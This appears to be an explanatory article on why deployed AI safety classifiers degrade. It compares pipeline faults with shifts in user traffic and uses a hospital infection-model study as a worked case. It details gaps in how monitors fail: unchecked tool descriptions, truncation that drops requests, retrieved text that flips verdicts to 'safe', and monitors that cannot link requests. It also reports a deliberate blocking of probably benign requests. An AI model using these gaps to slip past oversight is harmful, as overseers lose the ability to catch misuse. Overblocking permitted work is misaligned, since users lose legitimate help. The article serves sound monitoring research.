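# Why deployed safety classifiers get worse: separating data-pipeline changes from changes in user traffic

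## What a safety classifier does and why its accuracy can fall after deployment

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for harm, so that a company can block it, reroute it or send it for review. It checks the inputs or outputs of a larger language model, called the guarded model. Developers test a safety classifier on labelled examples before they deploy it, and it often performs worse in live use than in this offline test. The performance gap is performance in the offline test minus performance in live use, on the same measure. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations in the test and 80% in live use has a gap of ten percentage points.

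Users may cause part of that gap by sending things the test did not contain. The software between users and the classifier may also contribute by delivering the same conversation in a different form from the one developers tested. Either cause can lower measured accuracy by the same amount, so developers can't identify the cause from the drop alone.

### Inputs, outputs and consequences

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement. An application sends every pair of prompt and response to the classifier, which returns "safe" or "unsafe", and the application then passes or blocks the pair. The prompt usually contains more than the user typed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs safety classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*,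 these checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text that someone else wrote can therefore cause a user's request to be blocked.

Many classifiers return a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores at or above it.

What happens to flagged content depends on the product. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the system card (the safety documentation) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a classifier that can pause a reply while it is streaming to the user. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the reply either resumes or stops permanently. Accounts that repeatedly trigger such monitors may be reviewed or suspended. OpenAI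 acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks can also slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

### Three common kinds

A fine-tuned guard model is a language model that its developers have trained further solely to judge harm. Sandoval and Topcu tested three. Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard generate their verdicts as text, and software reads each verdict from the probabilities of the output tokens (the word pieces the model produces). Beaver has an added output layer that gives one number, which software compares with a threshold.

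A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) appended each user request to a fixed detection prompt, sent the combined text to one of Google's Gemini models and parsed the reply. This method gives a verdict directly, with no threshold to set.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the guarded model computes these anyway, running a probe takes very little extra compute. A probe also depends on the model it reads. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

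Companies often chain these kinds of classifier together. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) points out that the probe can flag a larger share of traffic without annoying many users, because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. But a harmful conversation that the probe fails to flag never reaches the stronger classifier, so a fault in the probe limits what the whole chain can catch.

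### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a classifier sees 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Even at this low rate, more than half of the 179 flags in the table fall on harmless conversations, because harmless conversations are much more common than harmful ones.

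Each of these figures describes only the set of items it was measured on. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that its safeguards had an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Recall on the harmful conversations in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower.

Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate, but it can't lower either. Where to set it depends on how serious each kind of error is judged to be. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the opposite preference, with a deliberate "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. A high false positive rate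 can therefore be deliberate, and it counts towards a performance gap only if it exceeds the rate in the offline test.

Two further measures use the scores directly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0; lower is better. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01, so the Brier score, their mean, is 0.1575.

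The Brier score responds to calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the items that it scores at 0.3 turn out to be harmful. AUROC doesn't depend on calibration or the threshold. Adding 0.1 to all four scores above doesn't change the order of any pair, so AUROC stays at 0.75, and a team that watches only AUROC would miss the shift. With a threshold of 0.6, however, the system would now flag the harmless item that originally scored 0.5.

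### One conversation, two routes

A user might ask a coding assistant why a server rejects logins, attach a long log file and, some turns later, ask for a script that guesses passwords.

The live path is the code and data stores through which content reaches the classifier in use. The application first gathers the new message, the earlier turns, the log file and perhaps some search results. Serving software puts these into a template that marks who wrote what, and may cut the text if it exceeds a length limit. The classifier scores the resulting text, possibly before the guarded model has finished its answer. A parser turns the classifier's output into a number or a verdict, another component compares it with the threshold and acts, and a logging system stores some version of what happened.

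The offline path starts from a saved conversation that includes the final answer and that a labeller has marked as harmful. A test script loads the conversation, applies its own template, sends the text to a copy of the classifier and adds the result to a table like the one above. No user is waiting for a reply, and there is no half-written answer to score. The classifier may have identical weights on both paths but receive different text.

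OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a difference between testing and deployment that affects a monitor for agents acting outside their instructions. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no persistent conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each request but cannot join them into a complete sequence. As a result, the monitor may see an agent's work as a whole in a test but only in separate pieces after deployment.

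### Four sources of a gap

Test-set mismatch is a difference between test data and live traffic that exists from the first day of deployment. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases derived from production traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. This mixture is good for finding weaknesses, but its proportions probably don't match a normal day's traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts. It missed 10% of short cyberattack requests and 88% of long ones, in which the request was surrounded by whole code repositories. A test set of only short prompts would have hidden the higher miss rate on long ones.

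Traffic shift is a change over time in the content users send. If users had sent short prompts at launch and started pasting in repositories six months later, the same weakness in the same probe would have appeared as traffic shift. Attackers also change their methods. Sandoval and Topcu note that a classifier's block rate does not show how much harmful content it misses, because that content is counted as passed traffic.

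Pipeline shift is a difference in how the same content is collected, transformed, scored or parsed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) isolated one form of it. They trained probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and replaced the underlying model with an updated version while keeping the probe, threshold and prompts the same. In the worst of 18 combinations of model update and dataset, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A rise of that size would turn the 99 false flags in the table above into about 1,500. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 combinations. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine combinations in the study's first phase, but in only two of the nine in the second phase, and in another of those nine it fell by at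 least half. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so the contrast between their results can't be attributed to either one alone.

Measurement change is a change in sampling, logging or labelling that moves the accuracy estimate while the classifier's decisions stay the same. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model as their labeller, and on one of their datasets it agreed with human labels on about 92% of the scored items. A classifier that always matched this labeller would score 100% against the model's labels and about 92% against the human ones. A team that switched labellers between the offline test and live monitoring could therefore record a gap of about eight points even if the classifier would still decide every conversation the same way.

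### Telling pipeline from traffic

The pipeline has changed if the same conversation gets a different score, and the traffic has changed if different kinds of conversations arrive. Both can happen at once, and each then accounts for part of the gap between test and live performance. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used this logic to divide the gap for a hospital's infection-risk model. For safety classifiers, the natural counterpart is replay, which rescores stored live traffic through the offline pipeline or stored test data through the live one.

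In this rule, "same" refers to the conversation as the user and the guarded model wrote it, before any software changed it. If a server cuts off the last third of a long conversation, the classifier reads a different text, but the cause is pipeline shift because the user sent nothing new. The rule also applies only within a single version of the classifier. Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The retraining must have changed many conversations' scores, but the new scores came from a new classifier, which needs its own offline test before anyone can identify a gap.

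After an update, the guarded model may answer old questions in new words, so a classifier that reads answers receives different text even though user behavior and the pipeline haven't changed. These changed answers fit neither side of the rule, so an analysis has to count them separately. The update can also produce different activations for identical text, which disturbs a probe in the way Shire and Kim measured and counts as pipeline shift. An analyst can tell the two effects apart by swapping the model while keeping all the text fixed, including the old answers.

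Pipeline shift and traffic shift need different remedies. Pipeline shift needs an engineering fix. In the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine combinations by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without any new labels. Traffic shift usually needs new training data, which can be expensive. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training of a probe that had missed 88% of long attacks, its miss rate fell to about 1%, but training cost 22 times as much. A team that mistakes one cause for the other may spend weeks labelling conversations when its classifier receives only two thirds of each one, or search its serving code for a bug while a new kind of attack goes through. Finding out which shift accounts for more of the performance gap in deployed safety classifiers requires measuring the two separately.

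## The hospital study that split a performance gap in two

Ötles and colleagues could measure the two causes separately because they could run one model, with fixed weights, on the same hospital records from two data pipelines. The model estimated each patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes gut infections and spreads in hospitals. Staff can use these estimates to isolate the patients most at risk or change their antibiotics before they fall ill.

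### One model and two routes for its data

The researchers trained the model on 175,934 stays between 2013 and 2017 at University of Michigan Health, which has more than 1,000 beds. An infection occurred in 1,589 of those stays, or 0.9%. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its inputs are 8,070 yes-or-no features covering medicines, laboratory results, diagnoses, vital signs, earlier stays and locations within the hospital. The researchers split the range of each numerical measurement into five bands and gave each band its own feature.

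The model scores each patient every day of their stay. To evaluate it, the researchers took the highest score from each stay and checked whether the patient tested positive before leaving. They excluded stays shorter than three days, and patients who tested positive in the two weeks before admission or the first two days of the stay, to predict only new infections acquired in the hospital.

Training and offline testing both used the university's research data warehouse. A nightly job copied most of the hospital's electronic records into a reporting database, and another job reshaped them for the warehouse. Entries usually took between a day and a week to arrive. That was fast enough for research on past patients but too slow for scoring current ones, so the team built a near-real-time feed that fetched current medicines, vital signs and locations with a delay of under eight hours. Older history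 still came from the warehouse. In safety-classifier terms, the warehouse was the offline path and the feed was the live path.

From 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, the team ran the model on the live feed for 26,864 stays, of which 188 (0.7%) involved an infection. Clinicians never saw the scores, so they couldn't act on a high one and prevent the infection it predicted. A safety classifier that blocks content doesn't have this advantage, because its decisions change what happens next. For comparison, the team used data extracted from the warehouse on 25,341 stays from roughly the same months a year earlier, with 157 infections (0.6%).

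### Adding a third dataset

Those two datasets differ in both the year and the data route, so comparing them gives the size of the gap but not its cause. After the live year, the team extracted that year's records again, this time through the warehouse, to create a third dataset with the live year's patients and the old route.

Call the earlier year's warehouse data ret (for retrospective), the live data pro (for prospective) and the live year's warehouse data ret′. Let p be the model's performance on a dataset, on a measure where higher is better. The performance gap is

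p(ret) − p(pro).

Subtracting p(ret′) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

p(ret) − p(pro) = [p(ret) − p(ret′)] + [p(ret′) − p(pro)].

The time term, p(ret) − p(ret′), compares performance on patients from two different years whose data came through the same route. Ötles and colleagues attribute this difference to temporal shift, meaning changes in the patients and in how the hospital treats them. The infrastructure term, p(ret′) − p(pro), compares performance on the same year's patients when their data came through two different routes. They attribute this difference to infrastructure shift, their name for pipeline shift. Either term is positive when performance fell and negative when it improved.

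The two terms add up to the gap whatever the three numbers are. But their names are accurate only if the two datasets compared in each term differ in just one respect.

The terms can also have opposite signs. If a pipeline fault lowers recall by three points in a year when easier cases raise it by three, the total gap is zero, and a team that watches only the total would miss the fault.

### Ranking and calibration give opposite answers

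The intervals for the separate terms come from Ötles's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2022), which continued the work. All ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier year, warehouse (ret) | 0.778 (0.744 to 0.815) | 0.163 (0.161 to 0.165) |
| Live year, warehouse (ret′) | 0.783 (0.755 to 0.815) | 0.186 (0.184 to 0.188) |
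| Live year, live feed (pro) | 0.767 (0.737 to 0.801) | 0.189 (0.186 to 0.191) |
| Time term | −0.005 (−0.051 to 0.036) | 0.023 (−0.003 to 0.084) |
| Infrastructure term | 0.016 (−0.022 to 0.058) | 0.002 (−0.021 to 0.064) |
| Total gap | 0.011 (−0.033 to 0.056) | 0.025 (0.016 to 0.110) |

For AUROC, the time term is 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so on warehouse data the model ranked patients slightly better in the live year. The infrastructure term is 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, which is larger than the total gap of 0.011 because the gain over time offset part of the loss from the live feed.

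Lower Brier scores are better, so the researchers negated each score before subtracting. The time term is −0.163 + 0.186 = 0.023. The infrastructure term is −0.186 + 0.189 = 0.003, which appears as 0.002 in the table because the researchers subtracted before rounding. The time term therefore makes up more than nine tenths of the loss in Brier score. The abstract describes the gap as "primarily due to infrastructure shift", which fits the AUROC estimates. On the Brier score the time term is larger, as Ötles and colleagues acknowledge in their results.

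The two measures can disagree because they respond to different changes in the scores. More than 99% of the patients stayed free of infection, so the Brier score is close to the average squared score of uninfected patients. Its square root, about 0.40 in the earlier year and 0.43 in the live year, gives a rough idea of how high those scores were. Both values are far above the actual infection rate. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.6% would have had a Brier score of about 0.006. Scores for uninfected patients evidently rose between the two years, and if scores for infected patients rose with them, the ranking would hardly change.

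An alarm with a fixed threshold does respond to such a rise. *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile* (Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the same Michigan model with a threshold based on the 95th percentile of past scores. The false positive rate rose from 3.6% in the earlier year to 5.0% on the live feed, which works out to an increase from about 900 false alarms to about 1,330. Recall fell from 21.5% to 18.9%. The paper counts slightly more infections than the 2021 paper does. By its count, the model caught 34 of 158 infected patients in the earlier year and 36 of 190 in the live year, five fewer than it needed to keep recall level.

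Nobody published a split of these threshold errors into time and infrastructure. The Brier result suggests that most of the extra false alarms were due to time, but confirming this would require a third measurement at the same threshold. Teams that run safety classifiers usually care most about errors at a threshold, so they would have to apply the formula to those errors directly.

The AUROC figures are imprecise because infections were rare. The intervals for all three AUROC terms include zero. The data are compatible both with no pipeline loss and with a loss more than three times the estimate. *Healthcare AI Implementation*, a page on Ötles's website, calls the degradation "pretty noticeable", which is a stronger claim than these intervals support.

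Ötles notes that, of the six terms, only the total Brier gap differs significantly from zero. But his interval for the Brier time term, −0.003 to 0.084, is hard to reconcile with the narrow intervals for the Brier scores themselves. The extreme ends of those intervals would put the loss over time between 0.019 and 0.027. The change in Brier score over time is therefore probably real, and it has better support than either of the AUROC terms.

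The split also depends on the baseline year. In 2018–2019 the model had an AUROC of 0.794 on data from the warehouse. With that year as the baseline, the total gap would be 0.027, the time term 0.011 and the infrastructure term still 0.016. The infrastructure term would still be the larger of the two, but the time term would be a loss instead of a small gain. The 2018–2019 AUROC may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used data from 2018 to decide which rare features to discard.

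### Tracing the pipeline loss

Ret′ and pro contain the same patients on the same days, so their scores can be compared patient by patient. The highest scores from the two routes had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays, or 0.2%, they differed by more than 0.5, half the possible range. In 41 of those 46, the live feed had failed to run on many of the patient's days, usually more than seven. The feed failed on 10 days in total between mid-December and February, when a fault in the admissions data delayed processing, and the model produced no scores on those days.

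An outage that affected only 46 of 26,864 stays could still lower AUROC noticeably. AUROC compares every infected patient with every uninfected one, so each of the 188 infected patients accounts for about 0.005 of the result. If the outage had moved three of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would have fallen by 0.016, the size of the whole infrastructure term. The effect of the outage therefore depends mainly on how many of the 46 patients were infected.

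The inputs differed far more often than the scores did. Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77%) had different values on the two routes for at least one patient on one day, and 1,612 (20%) differed in more than 1% of cases. Many such differences have little effect, because the feature has a small weight in the model or the change doesn't alter how patients rank.

To find which differences mattered, the researchers took the live dataset, replaced one group of features with the warehouse's values for the same patients and days, rescored the data and recorded the change in AUROC. If AUROC rose after a swap, the live version of that group was making the model less accurate. The swaps took a lot of computation, so the researchers ran them only on data from 10 July to 21 December, when the live AUROC was 0.769. Most of the outage fell after that period, so the results mainly reflect other faults.

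| Features taken from the warehouse | AUROC after the swap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medication history | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Current medicines | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

No other group changed AUROC by more than 0.001. The researchers gave no intervals for these changes, and the small ones may be noise, including the apparent harm from using the warehouse's vital signs. Medication history had more than three times the effect of any other group.

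That result seemed odd at first, because a patient's past medicines should be the same whichever path the data take, and the live path took most of its history from the warehouse. Ötles and colleagues initially pointed to the joins between sources. The warehouse lagged by up to a week, so the live path filled in the most recent days from its own tables. The live path also relied on administrative codes, which could change, to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays.

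After publication, the team found a simpler explanation. According to Ötles, the live database query limited every column to 256 characters, while the warehouse query allowed more. Most columns were shorter than that, but a list of past medicines could easily exceed the limit, and the model then received only the beginning of the list. The team fixed the fault by changing the live query's settings to match the warehouse query's.

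The team found two more faults while preparing the model for use. One involved the hospital census, the live list of current patients. The software smoothed each patient's daily scores with a running mean and, to save memory, deleted the stored scores of anyone who had left the census. But patients sometimes disappeared from the census mid-stay, possibly because the system recorded a procedure or test as a separate visit. Ötles gives the example of a patient who is in hospital from 1 to 21 March but missing from the census on the 10th. That patient gets no score on the 10th and the running mean restarts on the 11th, so the live and warehouse scores are very unlikely to match for the rest of the stay. The team solved this by waiting a week before deleting anyone's scores.

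The other fault was that the warehouse path grouped detailed diagnosis codes under broader headings and the live path handled them differently, although the 2021 paper had described their preprocessing as identical. This difference seems to have lowered accuracy only a little, which agrees with the swap result for diagnoses.

The hospital began using the model in patient care in late 2022. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.822 on patients admitted in 2021. That figure comes from a different set of patients, so it doesn't measure how much the repairs helped.

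### Faulty extraction and records that change later

The infrastructure term includes losses that engineers can repair and losses that they can't. The hospital locations and the shortened medicine lists are examples of faulty extraction, which is repairable. The records system sent the same location data down both routes, but the routes transformed it inconsistently. The correct locations and full medicine lists existed when the model needed them, so running the same code on both routes would restore them.

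Other differences arise because hospital staff keep editing the record. A doctor orders a medicine and later cancels it or changes the end date. A nurse enters vital signs late and gives them an earlier time. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result itself. The live feed may deliver exactly what the record contained that morning and still differ from the warehouse, which holds the edited version.

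Repairing the live feed can't close this part of the gap, because the edits hadn't been made when the model produced its score. The offline test includes those later edits, so the AUROC of 0.783 on ret′ overstates what the model could have achieved in live use. This overestimate accounts for part of the infrastructure "loss".

Ötles argues that with proper infrastructure the live data could match the warehouse data exactly and the loss would disappear. He concedes in a footnote that this would require accurately timestamped records that nobody changes, which hospitals don't have. To make the model rely less on entries that change, the researchers replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or revise, with records of the doses patients actually received, which arrive later but are more stable. They also recommend storing what the database contained at every moment, as Netflix does,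 so that developers can train and test a model on the information that would have been available at the time.

Feature swaps can't separate the loss caused by extraction faults from the loss caused by later edits, because replacing the live values for current medicines with the warehouse's corrects any faults and brings in the edits at the same time. The largest effect by far was in medication history, and Ötles traced it to the 256-character limit, so faulty extraction probably accounted for most of the pipeline loss in the months the swaps covered.

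Later edits to patient records may also increase the infrastructure term. The researchers extracted some of the live year's records soon after the patients had left. They expected the effect to be small because most changes happen within 30 days of discharge, but a later extraction would include more information added in hindsight and could show a larger gap.

### How far the split can be trusted

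The study covers one model at one hospital system, in a year dominated by COVID-19. The pandemic probably affected the time term in particular. When both years' data came from the warehouse, only 116 features (1.4%) differed significantly between the years in how often they applied. These included 7 of the 10 features for colonization pressure, a measure of how common the bacterium is among nearby patients. The hospital had opened new COVID-19 units, and fewer patients were coming to existing ones.

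Ötles and colleagues suggest that these changes made the prediction task easier. Stricter precautions may have prevented many infections that spread inside the hospital, so a larger share of the remaining cases may have been patients exposed before they arrived. A model can identify those patients by recognising who is susceptible, without also predicting who will be exposed. This is a hypothesis, and the earlier year also included the first months of the pandemic. An ordinary year might have produced a time term with the opposite sign. Kamineni and colleagues found no drop in AUROC at a second hospital with its own model, but they didn't split that result into time and infrastructure.

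The confidence intervals for the infrastructure term are also probably too wide. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of patients and recalculating the result for each. They sampled ret′ and pro independently, although both datasets contain the same patients. Drawing the same patients for both would cancel much of the random variation. The pipeline loss in AUROC may therefore be better established than the published interval suggests.

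The researchers selected patients differently in the two years, which casts more doubt on the split. In the warehouse data for the earlier year, they identified hospital patients by class codes, administrative labels that can change during and after a stay. These codes weren't reliable enough for live use, so for the live year they used the hospital census instead. By the study's definition, the effect of this pipeline change belongs in the infrastructure term.

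The formula puts any effect of the census in the time term. Ötles and colleagues built ret′ by extracting warehouse records for the patients already in the live dataset, which is why both datasets contain exactly 26,864 stays. Comparing ret′ with pro therefore can't detect any effect of the census, because the patients are the same. Ret and ret′ differ in both year and selection method. A stay that the census missed entirely would be absent from both ret′ and pro, so it wouldn't affect the infrastructure term.

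A fourth dataset would solve this. Call it ret″: the live year's records from the warehouse, with patients chosen by class code as in the earlier year. The time term then splits again:

p(ret) − p(ret′) = [p(ret) − p(ret″)] + [p(ret″) − p(ret′)].

p(ret) − p(ret″) is the effect of the new year alone, and p(ret″) − p(ret′) is the effect of selecting patients from the census, which would move from the time term to the infrastructure term. The selection effect may well be small, since the two years' patients had the same median stay of five days and nearly the same age and infection rate. But the AUROC time term is only −0.005, so even a small selection effect could change its sign. If the census brought in more patients with high scores, selection could also explain some of the rise in Brier score that the study attributes to time.

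## How the pipeline changes what a safety classifier sees and reports

The hospital's largest pipeline loss came from a 256-character limit in one database query, and the model kept producing plausible scores throughout. Similar faults can enter a safety classifier's live path at four points: when software assembles the text, when a language model turns it into activations, when a parser turns the classifier's output into a score or verdict, and when the system compares the score with a threshold. Not every point matters to every classifier. A guard model that reads text doesn't depend on the guarded model's activations, and a probe outputs a number that needs little parsing.

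### Assembling the text

The first step combines the user's new message, the earlier turns, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), attached files and search results into one sequence of tokens. In an offline test, that sequence is often a single benchmark prompt in the format the classifier's developers recommend.

Length limits remove text from the beginning or end of a conversation, depending on how the software is set up. If a user pastes in a long log file and later asks for a script that guesses passwords, software that keeps the beginning will retain the log and drop the request. Keeping the end preserves the request but may remove earlier turns, which could be the only evidence that the server belongs to someone else. A classifier that receives only the last message loses all the earlier turns, and a request like "now do the same for the other server" looks harmless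 without them.

Some text never reaches the classifier. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted moderation service, checks on requests that use tools cover the arguments the model passes to a tool and the output the tool returns, when these appear in the conversation. They don't cover tool names, descriptions or schemas. The guarded model reads tool descriptions, so harmful instructions placed there would reach it unchecked. An offline test that pastes everything into one block of text would miss this gap.

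The chat template, which marks who wrote what, can also differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested five guard models under seven templates and found gaps of 1.0 to 20.7 percentage points between a model's best and worst accuracy. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that the formats for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard already include a start-of-text marker. If the tokenizer adds another, every later token moves by one position, and code that looks for the verdict at a fixed position reads the wrong token. WildGuard also comes without a chat template, so each team has to reproduce the format from the developers' reference code.

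Prompted language models are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless prompts containing alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") with harmful ones that use the same words. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut this to 33%, and rewording the instructions instead cut it to 49%. On an ethics benchmark, the letter swap lowered Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate from 26% to 4% but raised its false negative rate from 6% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate on XSTest stayed between 16% and 24% in all three versions. An engineer who tidies up a prompt before launch could therefore change a classifier's error rates a lot or hardly at all, and can't tell which without a new test.

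### Adding retrieved documents

Many applications look up documents to help the guarded model answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The classifier may receive those documents along with the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measures how often adding the documents changes the classifier's verdict.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and found the five best-matching passages in English Wikipedia for each. Five guard models then judged every query with and without its passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards. The researchers also tested the guards on 54,179 answers from eight language models, keeping each answer the same and adding or removing passages only in the accompanying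 query. A "flip" is any change in the verdict.

| What the guards judged | Average flip rate | Share of flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful queries | 8.4% | 64% |
| Harmless queries | about 14% | 33% |

The share for answers comes from 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand. On harmful queries, the flip rate ranged from 3% to 24% across the five guards, and Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate. About 90% of its flips were from right to wrong, so the passages raised its false negative rate by roughly 19 percentage points (24% × 0.9 minus 24% × 0.1). But on harmless queries, Llama Guard 4 had the lowest flip rate.

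Harmless Wikipedia text made the guards more likely to judge both harmful and harmless queries "safe". They missed more harmful queries and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, much as they would with a higher flagging threshold. She et al. suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated. A team that tracked only overall accuracy on a mixed test set could miss the change, because the gains on harmless queries would offset some of the losses on harmful ones.

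A single passage caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few. When gpt-oss-20B judged answers, for instance, the flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. Random passages caused somewhat fewer flips than relevant ones for most guards, but not for Llama Guard 4 judging queries. A different search method lowered the rates but did not eliminate the flips. The tests with eight or more passages excluded Llama Guard 2 because most inputs no longer fitted its context window. A live system must shorten such inputs or return an error.

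These flips count as pipeline shift, since the user typed the same question and the application added the rest. They produce a performance gap only if the developers tested the guard on bare queries. The exact rates may differ in other systems, because the harmful queries came from benchmarks and a company's own documents may affect a guard differently than Wikipedia text does.

### A simulated collapse of activation-based classifiers

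Shire and Kim found that updating the guarded model shifted a probe's false positive rate but barely changed its AUROC. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*.

They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and ran them through two small Qwen models. For each comment they kept the activations at the last token, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers known as an embedding, and scaled it to length one. A logistic regression trained on these embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then altered the test embeddings to imitate a model update and scored them with the same classifier. With random noise of magnitude 0.02, which they equate to a rotation of about 1 degree, AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, and 72% of the classifier's errors came with confidence above 0.8. Its average confidence dropped only from 0.85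 to 0.73, so a team monitoring that average would have seen little sign of the problem.

The paper concludes that classifiers can fail under "realistic model updates", but the researchers didn't update a model. They say in an appendix that real updates may change embeddings differently, and they list the size of real drift as unknown.

The simulated drift was also much larger than the paper states. The published formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate. Across 896 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of

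0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

compared with a length of 1 for the embedding itself. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree would require noise with a total length of about 0.02.

Noise of this size could well ruin the classifier. The coordinates of a vector of length one with 896 entries have a root-mean-square size of 0.033, so a typical coordinate can't vary between comments by more than that. The noise is therefore at least 60% as large as the variation the classifier uses, and the ratio is higher if the comments have similar embeddings. The paper's explanation is weaker. It assumes a typical score of 1 and claims that classification falls to chance when noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.6, but noise of that size would push a score of 1 below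 zero only about 5% of the time.

A second kind of simulated drift is harder to explain. Here the researchers added one fixed vector to every embedding. If z is the embedding, w the classifier's weights, b its offset, v the fixed vector and σ the size of the drift, the new score before rescaling is

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ w·v.

The last term is the same for every comment, so it changes neither the ranking nor AUROC. Standardising each coordinate doesn't affect this argument, because the classifier subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every comment. Only rescaling each embedding to length one treats comments differently. At σ = 0.15, the largest drift in the main experiments, the lengths before rescaling would all be close to 1.01 and typically differ by about half a percent, so rescaling should hardly change the ranking. A fixed vector could still lower accuracy by moving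 many scores across the threshold, but the paper reports that AUROC itself fell to roughly 0.46 to 0.52 under every kind of drift.

The third kind, a partial rotation, raises similar doubts. At a drift of 0.15, the formulas turn an embedding by about 77 degrees with random noise, 13.5 degrees with the rotation and 8.5 degrees with the fixed vector. It would be surprising if all three did about the same damage, yet the paper reports slightly more damage from the rotation than from the noise. The code may not have matched the formulas. For example, if it skipped standardisation for the altered embeddings, AUROC could have collapsed under any type of drift, but that wouldn't fit the paper's report that drift below 0.01 did little harm. Without a rerun, the result for the fixed vector is not good evidence that a uniform shift in activations destroys a classifier.

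The paper also reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But it compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could come from model size.

### Activations after real updates

Several researchers have tested the effects of actual model updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied up to twelve updates to each model without changing the probes. Some updates were quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The rest were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Each of the 2,520 results is for one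 combination of model, update, detection task, layer and training sample.

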